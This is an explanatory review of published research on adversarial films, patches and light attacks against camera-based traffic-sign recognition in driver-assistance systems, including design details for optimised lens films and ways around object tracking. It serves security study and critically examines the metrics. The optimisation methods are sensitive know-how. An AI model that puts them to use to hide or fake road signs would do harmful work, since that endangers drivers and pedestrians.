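# Translucent patches and split-second attacks on driver-assistance cameras

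## How a driver-assistance camera recognises a sign, and how a film or a flash can interfere

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) is car equipment that warns, brakes or steers while a human driver remains responsible. Many rely on a camera behind the windscreen. One of their functions is traffic-sign recognition, which finds and reads road signs in the camera's images. This function is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen offered it.

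Someone who alters what the camera receives can make the system miss a stop sign, misread it, or brake for one that is not there. Researchers have studied two kinds of attack. In one, a film or patch that people hardly notice stays on the camera or in the scene. In the other, an image or a light appears for a fraction of a second. They were studied separately and work differently, but both act on the same chain of optics and software.

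### From light to the brakes

A car approaches a stop sign at a junction at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second. Light from the sign passes through the windscreen and the lens to the image sensor, an array of light-sensitive elements. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research, describes the steps that follow. The elements register only brightness, so a mosaic of tiny filters covers them to capture colour. The most common mosaic has one red, one blue and two green filters in every block of four, and car cameras often replace some of these with clear ones. Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which means they read out their rows one after another. A light that flickers faster than the sensor can read a whole picture therefore lands on some rows and misses others. A signal processor then fills in the missing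 colours, corrects the tones, removes noise and scales the picture to produce one frame.

The frame goes to an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score. It evaluates thousands of candidate boxes per frame, most of which contain nothing of interest. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) used a film on the lens to attack a detector that calculates the confidence score by multiplying the probability that a box contains any object by the probability that the object belongs to the class in question. The software discards every candidate whose score is below a fixed threshold. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) set that threshold at 0.5 in a sign-recognition system that they built on a small embedded computer and drove along a 26 km route.

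Suppose a detector gives a stop sign scores of 0.9 for "object" and 0.8 for "stop sign". Their product, 0.72, is comfortably above the threshold, so the detector reports the sign. If something lowers both scores to 0.7, the product falls to 0.49 and the sign drops out of the output, although each score alone still indicates a stop sign. An attacker can therefore hide a sign by pushing the product just below the threshold, without making the sign unrecognisable.

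The literature uses "one-stage" and "two-stage" to describe both detectors and whole sign-recognition systems. A one-stage *detector*, such as those of the YOLO family, computes boxes and classes in a single pass. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions and then classifies them, which takes longer but is usually more accurate. According to *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the detector in a one-stage *system* also identifies the type of sign, while in a two-stage system the detector finds the sign, the software crops it out, and a second network classifies the crop. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, note that one-stage systems lose accuracy as the number of sign types grows, and recent designs therefore split the work. The detector in *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time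 Driver Safety System* (2026) sorts signs into just four groups (prohibitory, mandatory, danger and other) before a small classifier picks one of 35 types. Mishra and colleagues' detector labels every sign simply as "a sign", crops it with a margin of a fifth of the box's width on either side, and leaves the choice among 41 classes to the second network.

Driving software links detections across frames into tracks, so a single frame rarely determines whether it registers an object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) takes the values for two tracking settings from earlier work. A new track starts only after an object has been detected in 6 consecutive frames, and an existing track ends only after the object has been missing for 60 consecutive frames. With a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, that means 0.2 seconds to start a track and 2 seconds to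 end one. A track would survive even if the detector missed the object in 59 of every 60 frames, so Jia and colleagues calculate that an attack that only erases detections has to succeed in at least 98 per cent of frames.

They also got around the safeguard by shifting a box slightly instead of only erasing it. In a digital test on 20 driving clips, manipulating two or three frames on average was enough to pull the track away from the real object. This shows that tracking handles random errors far better than deliberate ones.

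Mishra and colleagues' system similarly smooths its reading of each tracked sign by keeping the last five classifier results. Once one label appears often enough and with high enough confidence, the system locks it, and replaces it only with a label that is just as frequent and has clearly higher confidence. This step takes 0.07 milliseconds and raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over frame-by-frame reading. Under attack, the lock protects whichever label the system locks first, right or wrong. Some production cars retain a detected sign for much longer than any tracker does.

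In another *SoK* survey, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) divide the work of an automated vehicle into perception, planning and control, and point out that each module treats the previous module's output as correct. The car may therefore fail to slow for a stop sign that perception misses, or brake for one that isn't there. In many cars, the system only shows a symbol on the dashboard or gives a warning, so the harm depends on how much the driver relies on it. Other sensors help less with signs than with obstacles, because radar or a laser scanner can confirm that something stands at the roadside but not what is painted on it. Stored maps can help catch a false reading, though Zimmer and colleagues observe that maps are often missing or out of date on new roads and in construction zones.

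In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) measured the delay from camera to planner in a production control unit from Sony Honda Mobility, which is more capable than a basic driver-assistance camera. The camera takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, the main software runs in 100-millisecond cycles, and the planner's output comes an average of 296 milliseconds after the shutter. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres. Sign recognition runs in a side module, and the software projects its results forward to the right moment before merging them with the rest.

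The same unit shows that designs are starting to move away from relying on the modular chain alone. A second path leads from intermediate image features straight to a planned trajectory. In normal operation this path steers the car, while the modular chain checks the route and the traffic rules. The direct path has no separate stop-sign score that an attack could push below a threshold. Altered pixels still enter the network, but studies of sign detectors do not show how those pixels affect it.

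### What an attack changes, and from where

An adversarial patch is a physical pattern designed to make a vision model err. It covers only part of the picture. According to *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), older digital attacks add a faint disturbance to every pixel of an image file, while a patch can be a sticker or a poster and keeps working when it turns or changes size in the image.

Zhu and colleagues also separate three effects:

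- *Hiding* makes the system miss a real object.
- *Altering* makes it misread one, for instance a stop sign as a speed limit.
- *Creating* makes it report an object that is not there.

In a two-stage system, hiding and creating signs are attacks on the detector, while altering a sign is an attack on the classifier, which receives a good crop but misidentifies the sign in it. Altering can be untargeted, when any wrong answer will do, or targeted, when the attacker wants a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve and more dangerous, since classifying a stop sign as a speed limit gives the car a positive instruction to keep moving.

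A creating attack must meet one further condition, because otherwise every genuine stop sign would count as an attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) requires that people do not take the object for the sign. In its user study, 68 per cent of participants identified one earlier type of fake, which carried the word STOP, as a stop sign, so it fooled most of them as well as the machine. For the paper's own pattern, the figure was 21 per cent.

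Where the interference is placed determines what the attacker must be able to reach. A film on the lens changes every image the camera takes, so one film can interfere with the camera's view of every stop sign on a journey, but it affects only that car. The attacker also needs access to the camera. Zolfi and colleagues assume this access and suggest the supply chain as a possible route. For a patch on the sign, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (a different group from the one that studied tracking), assume an attacker who can touch the sign but has no access to the car, its internal network or its software. Every passing car encounters such a patch, which also makes discovery more likely.

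An attack with light requires no contact with the sign or the camera. The light can fall on the sign, on another surface or directly on the camera, or it can come from an image on a roadside screen. The attacker needs a line of sight, enough brightness to compete with daylight, and either some equipment near the road or control over equipment already there. The light doesn't have to be brief to escape a driver's notice. Zimmer and colleagues shone near-infrared light onto signs. People cannot see this light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it, mostly as a shift in its red channel. Blinding a camera with a strong beam is cruder, because it disables the whole picture and the system can detect that it has lost its view.

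An attacker with physical access to the camera may still not know how its software works. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the inner workings of the model, including its learned weights, and can calculate which change to the pattern lowers the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but can submit images and study the model's outputs, or design the pattern on an openly available model and hope that it also works on the target. Zimmer and colleagues assume the first approach, with an attacker who can read the model's output probabilities. Success in the second is called transfer. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, put transfer in a separate "grey-box" category, while Wang and colleagues treat it as the most realistic black-box case, because carmakers do not publish their models. A white-box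 result on a research detector therefore shows the attacker's best case, and a transfer test is needed to begin to judge whether the attack would work on a car.

### What a film does to a pixel

A dot of ink on a lens does not appear in the picture as a dot of ink. Light from each point of the scene enters across the whole width of the lens, and the dot blocks only part of it. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, who put such dots in front of an image classifier's camera, describe the result as a small translucent spot with blurred edges. Given enough light, they found, a standard formula from computer graphics approximates it well. Opacity, or alpha, is the share of a pixel's colour that comes from the film, from 0 (clear) to 1 (solid):

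seen colour = scene colour × (1 − alpha) + film colour × alpha

The formula applies separately to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which run from 0 to 255. Suppose the red of a stop sign is (200, 30, 40) and the film is cyan, (0, 200, 200). At an alpha of 0.4, the red value becomes 200 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 120, the green value 30 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.4 = 98, and the blue value 40 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.4 = 104. The result is close to grey. At an alpha of 0.04, the same film gives about (192, 37, 46), which most people would still call the same red. The table adds the white of the lettering. All the colours are illustrative rather than taken from an experiment.

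| Opacity of a cyan film | Sign red | White lettering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (200, 30, 40) | (240, 240, 240) |
| 0.04 | (192, 37, 46) | (230, 238, 238) |
| 0.4 | (120, 98, 104) | (144, 224, 224) |

The film shifts every colour towards its own and multiplies the difference between any two scene colours by 1 − alpha. At an alpha of 0.4, the lettering keeps six tenths of its original contrast with the background and still stands out, but the redness that distinguishes a stop sign is almost gone.

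It is harder to explain why the fainter film affects a network, since the change it makes is so small. Guesmi and colleagues recount several explanations, one of which is that a network adds up very many small effects. In their example, changing each input value of a simple linear classifier by only 0.5, in whichever direction helps the attacker, raises the probability of a wrong class from 12 to 82 per cent. Researchers have not agreed on the cause, and the example overstates what a lens film can do, because a film cannot choose a direction for each pixel. Li and colleagues stress that the optics allow only blurred spots. Alpha is highest at the centre of a spot and fades outwards, in their model as alpha = alpha_max × exp(−d^β), where d is the squared distance from the centre, measured against the spot's radius, and β sets how abruptly the edge falls off.

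A lens film is also limited because it stays fixed in the image while the sign grows and drifts outwards as the car approaches, so one arrangement of spots has to work for signs of every size and position. The formula is a simplification, because exposure control and colour correction come after the film and can weaken or strengthen the tint.

### Translucent in space, split-second in time

"Translucent" means that some of the scene still comes through at a given pixel, regardless of how long the effect lasts. A film on a lens, for example, acts in every frame for as long as it stays there. In a split-second attack, the visible part lasts well under a second, but the image can be as solid as a real sign during that moment. The best-known examples are phantoms, which are flat images of an object, projected or shown on a screen, that a system treats as real. Some attacks need both descriptions,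 such as a triggered patch that hangs in place for weeks and is harmless until light or sound activates it.

A flash has to last long enough for the software to detect it. Mishra and colleagues run their detector on every third frame, which at 30 frames a second means ten searches a second, so an image that lasts less than a tenth of a second can fall between two of them. If a system requires six consecutive detections before it starts tracking an object, a flash shorter than about 0.2 seconds has no effect. Carmakers do not publish these settings, which differ between systems, so researchers have to measure the shortest flash that works.

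A film does not have to be timed, but its effect can also depend on a fraction of a second. A distant sign looks small and gets a low score, which normally rises past the threshold as the car approaches. A film that lowers the score delays that crossing, and at 50 km/h a delay of half a second leaves seven metres less for braking. Because the film is in place before the sign comes into view, it only has to prevent the first run of six frames, rather than outlast an existing track for 60.

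### Average precision and attack success rate

Average precision scores a detector on one class of object, such as stop signs, and accounts for both missed objects and false reports; higher is better. To calculate it, one first ranks all the detector's reports of stop signs by confidence. A report counts as correct if its box overlaps a real sign enough, commonly by at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. The precision at each correct report is the share of reports up to that point in the ranking that were correct. Average precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of real signs, so a sign that the detector never finds adds zero. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the numbers. The mean over all classes is called mAP, and "mAP@50" means mAP calculated with the half-overlap rule.

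Suppose a test contains four stop signs. The detector reports, in order of confidence, two signs, a red billboard and a third sign, and misses the remaining sign. Average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 0) / 4, or 69 per cent. If a film then hides the second sign on the list, average precision falls by 27 points to (1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 42 per cent. Yet the film has hidden 25 per cent of the signs in the test, and 33 per cent of those the detector found before. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Researchers do not always distinguish them. Zolfi and colleagues, for example, give 42.27 per cent in one place as the share of stop signs that their film hid and in another as the loss of average precision.

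Mishra and colleagues tested three published sign-recognition models first on selected still images and then on every frame of the videos those images came from. Without any attack, the models' mAP@50 fell from between 90 and 94 per cent on the stills to between 60 and 70 per cent on the full videos. Blur, glare and poor light already make a detector miss many signs, so a count of signs missed during an attack means little without a matching count for the same camera without the attack.

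Attack success rate is the share of frames, or of trials, in which an attack has its intended effect. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, a film might hide a sign in half of the frames during an approach, while the system needs six detections in a row to start tracking the sign. If the misses fall on every other frame, the system never gets six in a row and never registers the sign, so the trial counts as a complete success for the attack even though the success rate by frames is 50 per cent. If the misses all fall in the first half of the approach, the success rate by frames is the same, but the system does start tracking the sign, late and with less road left for braking.

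## Printed films on the lens that hide stop signs

The first printed film for a camera lens targeted an image classifier, a network that gives a whole picture a single label. Li and colleagues put a mostly translucent sticker with a few small dots on a lens and got the network to label a computer keyboard as a mouse. They report that in a simulation, where software added ten dots to stored photographs, the network gave the wrong label they had chosen for 49.6 per cent of the pictures. Their printed stickers had six dots and succeeded on an average of about 52 per cent of video frames.

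### Fitting the pattern to what a printer can make

One sticker has to work for every keyboard that the camera sees, at any angle and distance. Researchers call such a pattern universal. To find one, Li and colleagues took many pictures of the true class and searched for the film that gives the largest sum, over all the pictures, of

loss(true class) − loss(target class)

The loss is a number that grows as the network gives a class less probability. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so the true class's loss minus the target's is the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the true class's. If the network gives a picture 0.6 for the true class, "keyboard", and 0.1 for the target, "mouse", the difference is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. A film that changes the two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5 raises the difference to ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.9, and the network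 now classifies the picture as "mouse".

On its own, this calculation tends to produce films that nobody can make. Other researchers had usually designed a pattern in software and then tried to manufacture it, but Li and colleagues started with what they could print. They printed a single dot on a transparent sheet, photographed the same scene with and without it, and adjusted a simulated dot until the simulated picture matched the photograph as closely as possible. After repeating this with 50 dots, they chose a single size, maximum opacity and edge softness for all dots. They also compared printed colours with the colours that the camera recorded, and kept the ten that most often caused errors when a single dot appeared at a random place. They then had to choose only each dot's position and its colour from those ten.

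Li and colleagues found that shrinking a printed dot below a certain size makes the spot in the picture more transparent but no smaller, so dots below that size don't give finer control.

These restrictions weaken the attack. Without them, a simulated pattern made the network label street signs as "projector" in 83 per cent of test pictures, but it needed colours and an opacity that a printed sticker cannot provide. With six realistic dots, the network labelled street signs as "guitar pick" in 34 per cent of test pictures. The comparison is rough because the target labels differ. Finding good positions for the dots was also difficult, because the software had no useful information about where to move a dot that started in the wrong place. Li and colleagues therefore tried every position on a coarse grid in every colour, one dot at a time, and kept the best choice. They repeated this until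 nothing improved, then fine-tuned the positions.

In the simulated keyboard attack, the success rate rose with the number of dots, from 27.9 per cent with one to 38.2 per cent with seven and 49.6 per cent with ten, with no sign of levelling off. The printed stickers had only six dots so that viewers would mistake them for dust.

For the physical test, the team made five stickers and filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug, with 1,000 frames per sticker. The sticker designed to make the network label the street sign a guitar pick succeeded in 605 frames, and the network labelled the sign correctly in only 194. The weakest sticker made the network label the mug a candle in 427 frames. On average, the network was right in 27 per cent of frames.

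Li and colleagues point out that rotating or cropping an ordinary photograph can also fool a classifier, so errors alone are weak evidence that the sticker works. Hits on the chosen label are much stronger evidence, because random interference would be very unlikely to produce "guitar pick" 605 times in 1,000. However, the video results include no recording of the same objects without a sticker, and 1,000 frames of one street sign are so similar that they are closer to one case than to 1,000.

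### Why a detector is harder to fool

A classifier gives each picture one label, usually for the object that dominates it, and the attacker has to change only that label. An object detector produces many candidate boxes, and several usually cover the same sign. If a film suppresses the best box, the detector can still detect the sign using another box a few pixels away, so the film has to push the confidence scores of all these boxes below the detection threshold. The sign may also be small and anywhere in the picture.

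An earlier attack gave some reason to doubt that this would work. Li and colleagues note that stickers on a stop sign had made a classifier label it as a speed limit sign but did not fool the leading detectors of the time.

Zolfi and colleagues, who presented their film at a computer-vision conference in 2021, wanted the detector to miss all stop signs but still detect other objects. They chose this goal because a film that also hid every car and pedestrian would be hardly different from tape over the lens, and a system can check for an obstructed lens.

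### Eight ovals

Their film consists of soft-edged coloured ovals, eight in the main experiments. The software optimises each oval's position, colour, radius within set limits, and a slant in two directions that turns a circle into a tilted oval. The researchers choose by hand the number of ovals, their maximum opacity and how the opacity falls off towards the edge.

The fall-off follows the rule

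alpha = alpha_max × (1 − s × d^β)

where d is the squared distance from the centre, measured so that it is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge, s sets how faint the edge becomes, and β how abruptly the drop comes. In the main experiments alpha is 0.4 at the centre, still about 0.39 halfway out, and 0.04 at the edge. Each oval is thus a nearly even tint with a blurred rim. The shape does some of the work that other attacks leave to the optimisation. Designers of patches often add a penalty for sharp colour changes between neighbouring pixels, and here the rule makes such changes impossible inside an oval.

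Zolfi and colleagues also avoided the grid search. They described each oval's position with continuous numbers instead of whole pixels, so a tiny shift only slightly changes the picture and the detector's scores. The software can then calculate, for all the ovals' properties at once, which direction of change helps the attack, and adjust each property slightly in that direction. This needs full access to the detector's weights, so the attack is white-box.

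### The four terms of the loss

"Helps the attack" needs a definition, and the loss supplies it. In this study a lower loss is better for the attacker:

total loss = w1 × stop-sign confidence + w2 × box overlap + w3 × change in other classes + w4 × distance from printable colours

The four weights add up to 1.

*Stop-sign confidence* is the product of the detector's scores for "object" and "stop sign". In preliminary experiments, Zolfi and colleagues got adequate results only when they tried to lower this product, rather than either score alone.

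*Box overlap* measures how well the predicted box matches the true outline of the sign. An attack that lowers it moves the predicted box away from the sign, which can do damage even when the confidence stays above the threshold. Average precision can therefore fall while the detector still reports a stop sign nearby.

*Change in other classes* is the average difference in confidence with and without the film across the other classes in the picture. It keeps the ovals from interfering with the detection of cars, people and traffic lights.

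*Distance from printable colours* is a penalty that sums the distance from each colour in the film to the nearest printable colour. To keep colours printable, Li and colleagues had instead allowed only ten that they had already printed and photographed. The penalty is less strict, since the optimiser can still use unprintable colours if they improve the rest of the objective enough.

Zolfi and colleagues tried many combinations of weights, letting those for the first two terms drop to zero to test whether the attack needed both. The best combination kept both and gave stop-sign confidence about seven times the weight of the other classes. The design therefore allows some harm to the detection of other objects, because the optimiser will accept a change to the ovals that lowers stop-sign confidence by 0.01 even when it shifts the average confidence of the other classes by 0.07.

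### Results on stored pictures

Zolfi and colleagues attacked a YOLOv5 detector trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories. They used eight of the categories: stop signs, traffic lights, fire hydrants, people, bicycles, cars, buses and trucks. They gathered about 1,750 pictures with stop signs from three driving datasets. They designed the film using two of the datasets and tested it on the third, about 500 frames from American driving videos, so the film had to work on streets and cameras not used in its design.

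Without a film, the detector's average precision for stop signs was 95.17 per cent. With an optimised pattern of eight simulated ovals at a maximum opacity of 0.4, it fell to 52.7 per cent. The pattern also lowered average precision for the other classes from 100 to 82.69 per cent. That drop was about ten points larger than with a random arrangement of eight ovals, even though the optimisation includes a term meant to protect those classes.

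YOLOv5 reached 100 per cent without the film because it was scored against its own output. Two of the datasets, including the one for testing, label only traffic signs, so Zolfi and colleagues used YOLOv5 to label the cars, people and other objects, and treated those labels as the truth. The 82.69 per cent therefore measures how far the film changes the detector's output. It excludes objects that YOLOv5 never found, and counts a false alarm that vanishes under the film as a loss.

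Making the ovals more opaque hides more signs but also interferes more with the detection of other objects. The table shows how many percentage points of average precision the detector lost with a film of eight ovals, compared with no film, in tests by Zolfi and colleagues.

| Maximum opacity | Points lost, stop signs | Points lost, other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 25.0 | 11.8 |
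| 0.4 | 42.5 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.4 | 18.1 |
| 0.7 | 56.6 | 21.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.6 | 29.6 |

The film is nearly harmless at an opacity of 0.1, so a tint too faint to see poses little danger. Most of the effect appears as opacity rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Beyond 0.7, the attacker gains two points on stop signs but loses eight on everything else, and a person looking at the picture would notice the ovals.

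The number of ovals has a similar but less regular effect. At an opacity of 0.4, average precision for stop signs was 91.15 per cent with three ovals, 77.45 with five, 65.01 with seven and 53.11 with eight. Ten ovals lowered it no further than eight did, but reduced precision for the other classes by five more points. Zolfi and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to overlapping ovals. Overlap does not explain the 12-point drop between seven and eight as easily. Each search starts from a random arrangement, and the paper reports one value per setting, so part of the difference between neighbouring settings may be luck. If so, the main result could come from a film that worked somewhat better than is typical.

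Zolfi and colleagues also tested the same film on two detectors they had not used to design it. On YOLOv2, an older relative of the original target, average precision for stop signs fell from 81.54 to 57.36 per cent. On Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector with a different structure, it fell from 94.31 to 54.53 per cent, almost as large a loss as on the original target. Average precision for the other classes fell by about four points on YOLOv2 and about eight on Faster R-CNN.

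That is a strong transfer result for a pattern of eight blurred ovals, and it suggests that the film exploits something the three networks share. But the networks were already similar because all three were trained on COCO, whereas a carmaker trains on recordings from its own cameras. The transfer tests also did not include a random film for comparison, so they do not show how much of the loss eight random ovals would have caused.

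### A printed film in front of a webcam

For the physical test, the team printed the film on a transparent sheet and fixed it to the lens of a webcam. The webcam filmed a computer screen that played the test videos, and the team used YOLOv5 in place of the car's software. They first recorded which stop signs and other objects YOLOv5 detected without the film. The measure was now the share of these objects that it no longer detected with the film on.

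| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Ovals in random places and colours produce about half of the headline effect, as the table's random-ovals row shows. Optimisation adds nearly 22 percentage points for stop signs but only about two for other objects, and this selectivity is the study's main achievement. Most of the 21.54 per cent of other objects that went missing would have gone missing behind any film of this kind.

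It is less clear what makes the random film harmful. In the simulation, random ovals left the other classes with an average precision of nearly 93 per cent, but on the real lens the detector missed 19 per cent of those objects. These are different measures, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Still, a transparent sheet also scatters light and softens the picture, which the simulation leaves out. The published comparison includes no test with a blank sheet, which would have separated the sheet's effect from the ink's. It also lacks a test that records the screen twice without a film, which would have shown how many objects the detector finds in one recording and misses in the other because their scores are close to the threshold.

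The physical result of 42.27 per cent is the share of signs missed, while the simulated result of 42.47 per cent is a loss of average precision, so their closeness means little.

A screen also presents simpler conditions than a street. It is flat, stays at a fixed distance, and covers a much narrower range of brightness than a road with low sun and deep shade. The scenes on it had already passed through another camera, and the lens had no windscreen in front of it and no rain on it. A real road could weaken the film's effect, for example because exposure control compensates for part of the tint, or strengthen it, because signs in poor light start with lower scores. The test shows that an office printer can reproduce the pattern well enough to preserve its selectivity, but it does not establish a success rate for a moving car.

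### Plain films and the Tesla demonstration

The plain films in the table hid far more stop signs than the optimised one, but they also made the detector miss more than four fifths of all other objects. Zolfi and colleagues compare this to blocking the lens completely. An attacker who only wants the system to fail does not need to optimise the film, as long as neither the driver nor the system detects that the camera has become nearly useless.

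Even a plain tint can fool a classifier. Guesmi and colleagues describe Adversarial Color Film, which places a single coloured film between the lens and the object. It fooled a classifier in 82.1 per cent of cases in simulation, 80.8 per cent indoors and 86.7 per cent outdoors. Side effects on other objects do not arise in such a test, because a classifier gives each image a single label.

Zolfi and colleagues also used plain coloured films for their best-known demonstration, placing them on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a cyan film, the car's display showed a red traffic light as green, and with a red film the car failed to detect a stop sign. Cyan absorbs red light, so a lit red lamp loses the colour that identifies it. A red film tints the white letters and border of a stop sign, which reduces their contrast with the red background. These effects plausibly explain both results,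 but nobody outside the company can check how the car's software processed the images.

The car demonstration came before the main experiments and motivated them. Zolfi and colleagues state that their optimisation did not generate the films used in it. The demonstration shows that a production car of that time kept using a heavily tinted camera picture, at least for its display. They do not report the number of trials, and the test offers no evidence that eight faint ovals would fool the same car. Together, the car test and the webcam test do not show that an optimised film can selectively hide stop signs from a Tesla. The selective effect was shown with a webcam in front of a screen, and the film used on the car would probably have interfered with much else besides stop signs.

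### Signs that the detector finds too late

During the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues noticed that the detector found the stop sign in most scenes, but very late. They give no distances. This delay is probably a better indication of the danger than the 42.27 per cent figure.

A hidden sign tends to reappear at close range because it becomes larger in the camera image than the ovals. From far away, one oval can tint the whole sign, but close up it covers only part of the sign and leaves the letters and corners outside it clear. The sign may also drift out of the oval. To hide the sign until the end, the film would need suitable ovals along the sign's entire path across the image, and each additional oval makes the detector miss other objects.

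Robohub's *physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* describes the same pattern for stickers on the sign itself. YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected the altered stop sign only when the camera was about 3 to 4 feet (roughly one metre) away. As the camera approaches, the stickers grow with the sign in the image and keep covering the same part of it, which may help explain why the attack worked until the camera was so close.

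The effect of a delay in detecting the sign depends on the car's speed. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, a car braking hard on a dry road can stop in 14 metres once the brakes are fully on. If the system first detects the sign at 50 metres, the car has 36 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, before it must start braking. If the first detection comes at 20 metres, it has only 6 metres, or about 0.43 seconds.

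The software uses about half a second of that time. Six consecutive detections at 30 frames a second take 0.2 seconds, and in the production control unit described earlier, the planner's output came about 0.3 seconds after the shutter. This delay hardly matters if the system first detects the sign at 50 metres. If the first detection comes at 20 metres, a car that brakes automatically would start slightly too late and cross the line at about 13 km/h. If the system only warns the driver, and the driver needs another second to react, the car passes the line before the driver touches the brake. The film doesn't affect the driver's own view, though, so the driver may have seen the sign without the system's help.

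Suppose the detector would normally see the sign in every frame from 50 metres onwards, and the film makes it miss the sign in the first 42.27 per cent of those frames. By the same arithmetic, the first detection then comes at about 29 metres and leaves 1.1 seconds before braking must begin. If random ovals made it miss the first 20.57 per cent, the first detection would come at about 40 metres and leave 1.9 seconds. In this example, the optimised film leaves the driver 0.8 seconds less than random ovals do. This assumes that the misses come first, which a rate of missed objects cannot show. A table of first-detection distances with and without the film would show it, but Zolfi and colleagues did not publish one.

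### One strip, without access to the model

Designing the films described so far requires the detector's weights. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement and simplified the film to a single translucent strip across the whole picture, defined by its position, width, colour and opacity.

With so few numbers to choose, the attacker can find a good strip by trial and error. Particle swarm optimisation starts with a group of random strips and records the detector's confidence score for the sign behind each one. Each strip then changes slightly, partly continuing in its previous direction and partly moving towards its own best version so far and the best strip in the whole group. The search ends as soon as the detector fails to detect the sign or misreads it. The attacker does not see inside the model but needs its confidence score after every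 attempt, which a car does not normally display.

The target was again YOLOv5, this time further trained on Chinese traffic signs. In simulation, even the narrowest and faintest strip succeeded on 40.07 per cent of the signs the detector had previously found. The narrowest strip reached 93.75 per cent at an opacity of 0.3, and a strip half as wide as the picture reached 100 per cent at an opacity of 0.4. Colour made little difference across the 27 colours compared.

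These rates look far better than those of the eight ovals, but the task was easier. Misreading a sign counted as a success, while Zolfi and colleagues counted only signs that went undetected. The simulated attack also searched for a new strip for each picture, whereas the ovals had to work unchanged on hundreds of unfamiliar pictures. The study didn't test random strips for comparison. With the widest and most opaque strips, the search needed an average of only 1.23 attempts, which suggests that almost any strip would work at that setting. The narrow, faint strip at 0.3 needed about 82 attempts, so the search did contribute there.

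For the physical tests, the team attached strips to a phone camera and filmed printed signs indoors from 4.6 to 8.8 metres. The attack succeeded in 78.16 per cent of 1,630 frames when two identical signs were in view, and in 96.31 per cent of 4,772 frames when the two signs were different. The rate for the identical signs ranged from 45.45 per cent at 7 metres to 92.89 per cent at 5.8 metres, with no steady trend by distance.

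Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues also filmed real road signs outdoors, capturing 2,624 frames from three angles at distances of 4 to 12 metres. The 2024 conference version of their paper, *Adversarial Camera Patch*, gives the outdoor success rate as 83.31 per cent in the text but 88.31 per cent in the table comparing the attack with earlier ones. The average over the 27 combinations of distance and angle is just under 84 per cent, which supports the lower number. Even in the weakest combination, 12 metres at 45 degrees, the attack succeeded 55.56 per cent of the time.

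Testing on real signs outdoors is a clear step beyond testing on a computer screen. But all the test distances are shorter than the 14 metres that the car in the example above needs for braking. The tests show that the strip can disturb the detector even when a sign is close, but they don't cover the distances at which the car could still stop in time. They also don't count the other objects that the detector lost. The published version lists preserving the detection of other objects as a goal and illustrates it with a picture, but its tables cover only the signs under attack.

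The comparison with earlier films is weaker still, and its table cannot be used to rank the three films. The table sets the strip's 93.75 per cent in simulation against 49.6 per cent for the dots of Li and colleagues and 42.47 per cent for the ovals. Both older figures match those in the original papers and do not come from new runs on the same detector. The dots' figure is how often a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, while the ovals' figure is a loss of average precision. The table also lists an "outdoor" success rate of 73.26 per cent for the dots. This is exactly the share of frames that the classifier got wrong in Li and colleagues' five videos, three of which showed a keyboard or a coffee mug.

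The 2023 preprint also reports that the attack transfers to three other detectors. Simulated pictures that had fooled YOLOv5 also fooled Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet in 80.08 per cent of cases and Libra R-CNN in 65.04 per cent. The rates for physical pictures were higher, often 100 per cent, with a low of 61.7 per cent. In each case Tiliwalidi and colleagues tested only pictures that had already worked once, so the rates measure how often a successful picture works again, and the chance for a new picture is lower. They also report no test of the three detectors on the physical scenes without a strip, so the attack would show a 100 per cent success rate against a detector that could not read those signs anyway.

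The preprint also reports lower success rates on general objects from COCO than on Chinese signs. On the COCO objects, the narrowest strip at an opacity of 0.5 succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 33.6 per cent of cases and against RetinaNet in 44.35 per cent. On the signs, the same strip fooled YOLOv5 in 98.53 per cent. The detectors differ, but the sign task is also harder. A sign detector has to tell many similar signs apart, and a slight tint may be enough to make one look like another, while a general object such as a bus is easier to distinguish. A system that only has to find "a sign" and leaves the type to a second network might miss fewer signs at the first step and misread more at the second. Nobody appears to have tested a lens film on such a two-stage system.

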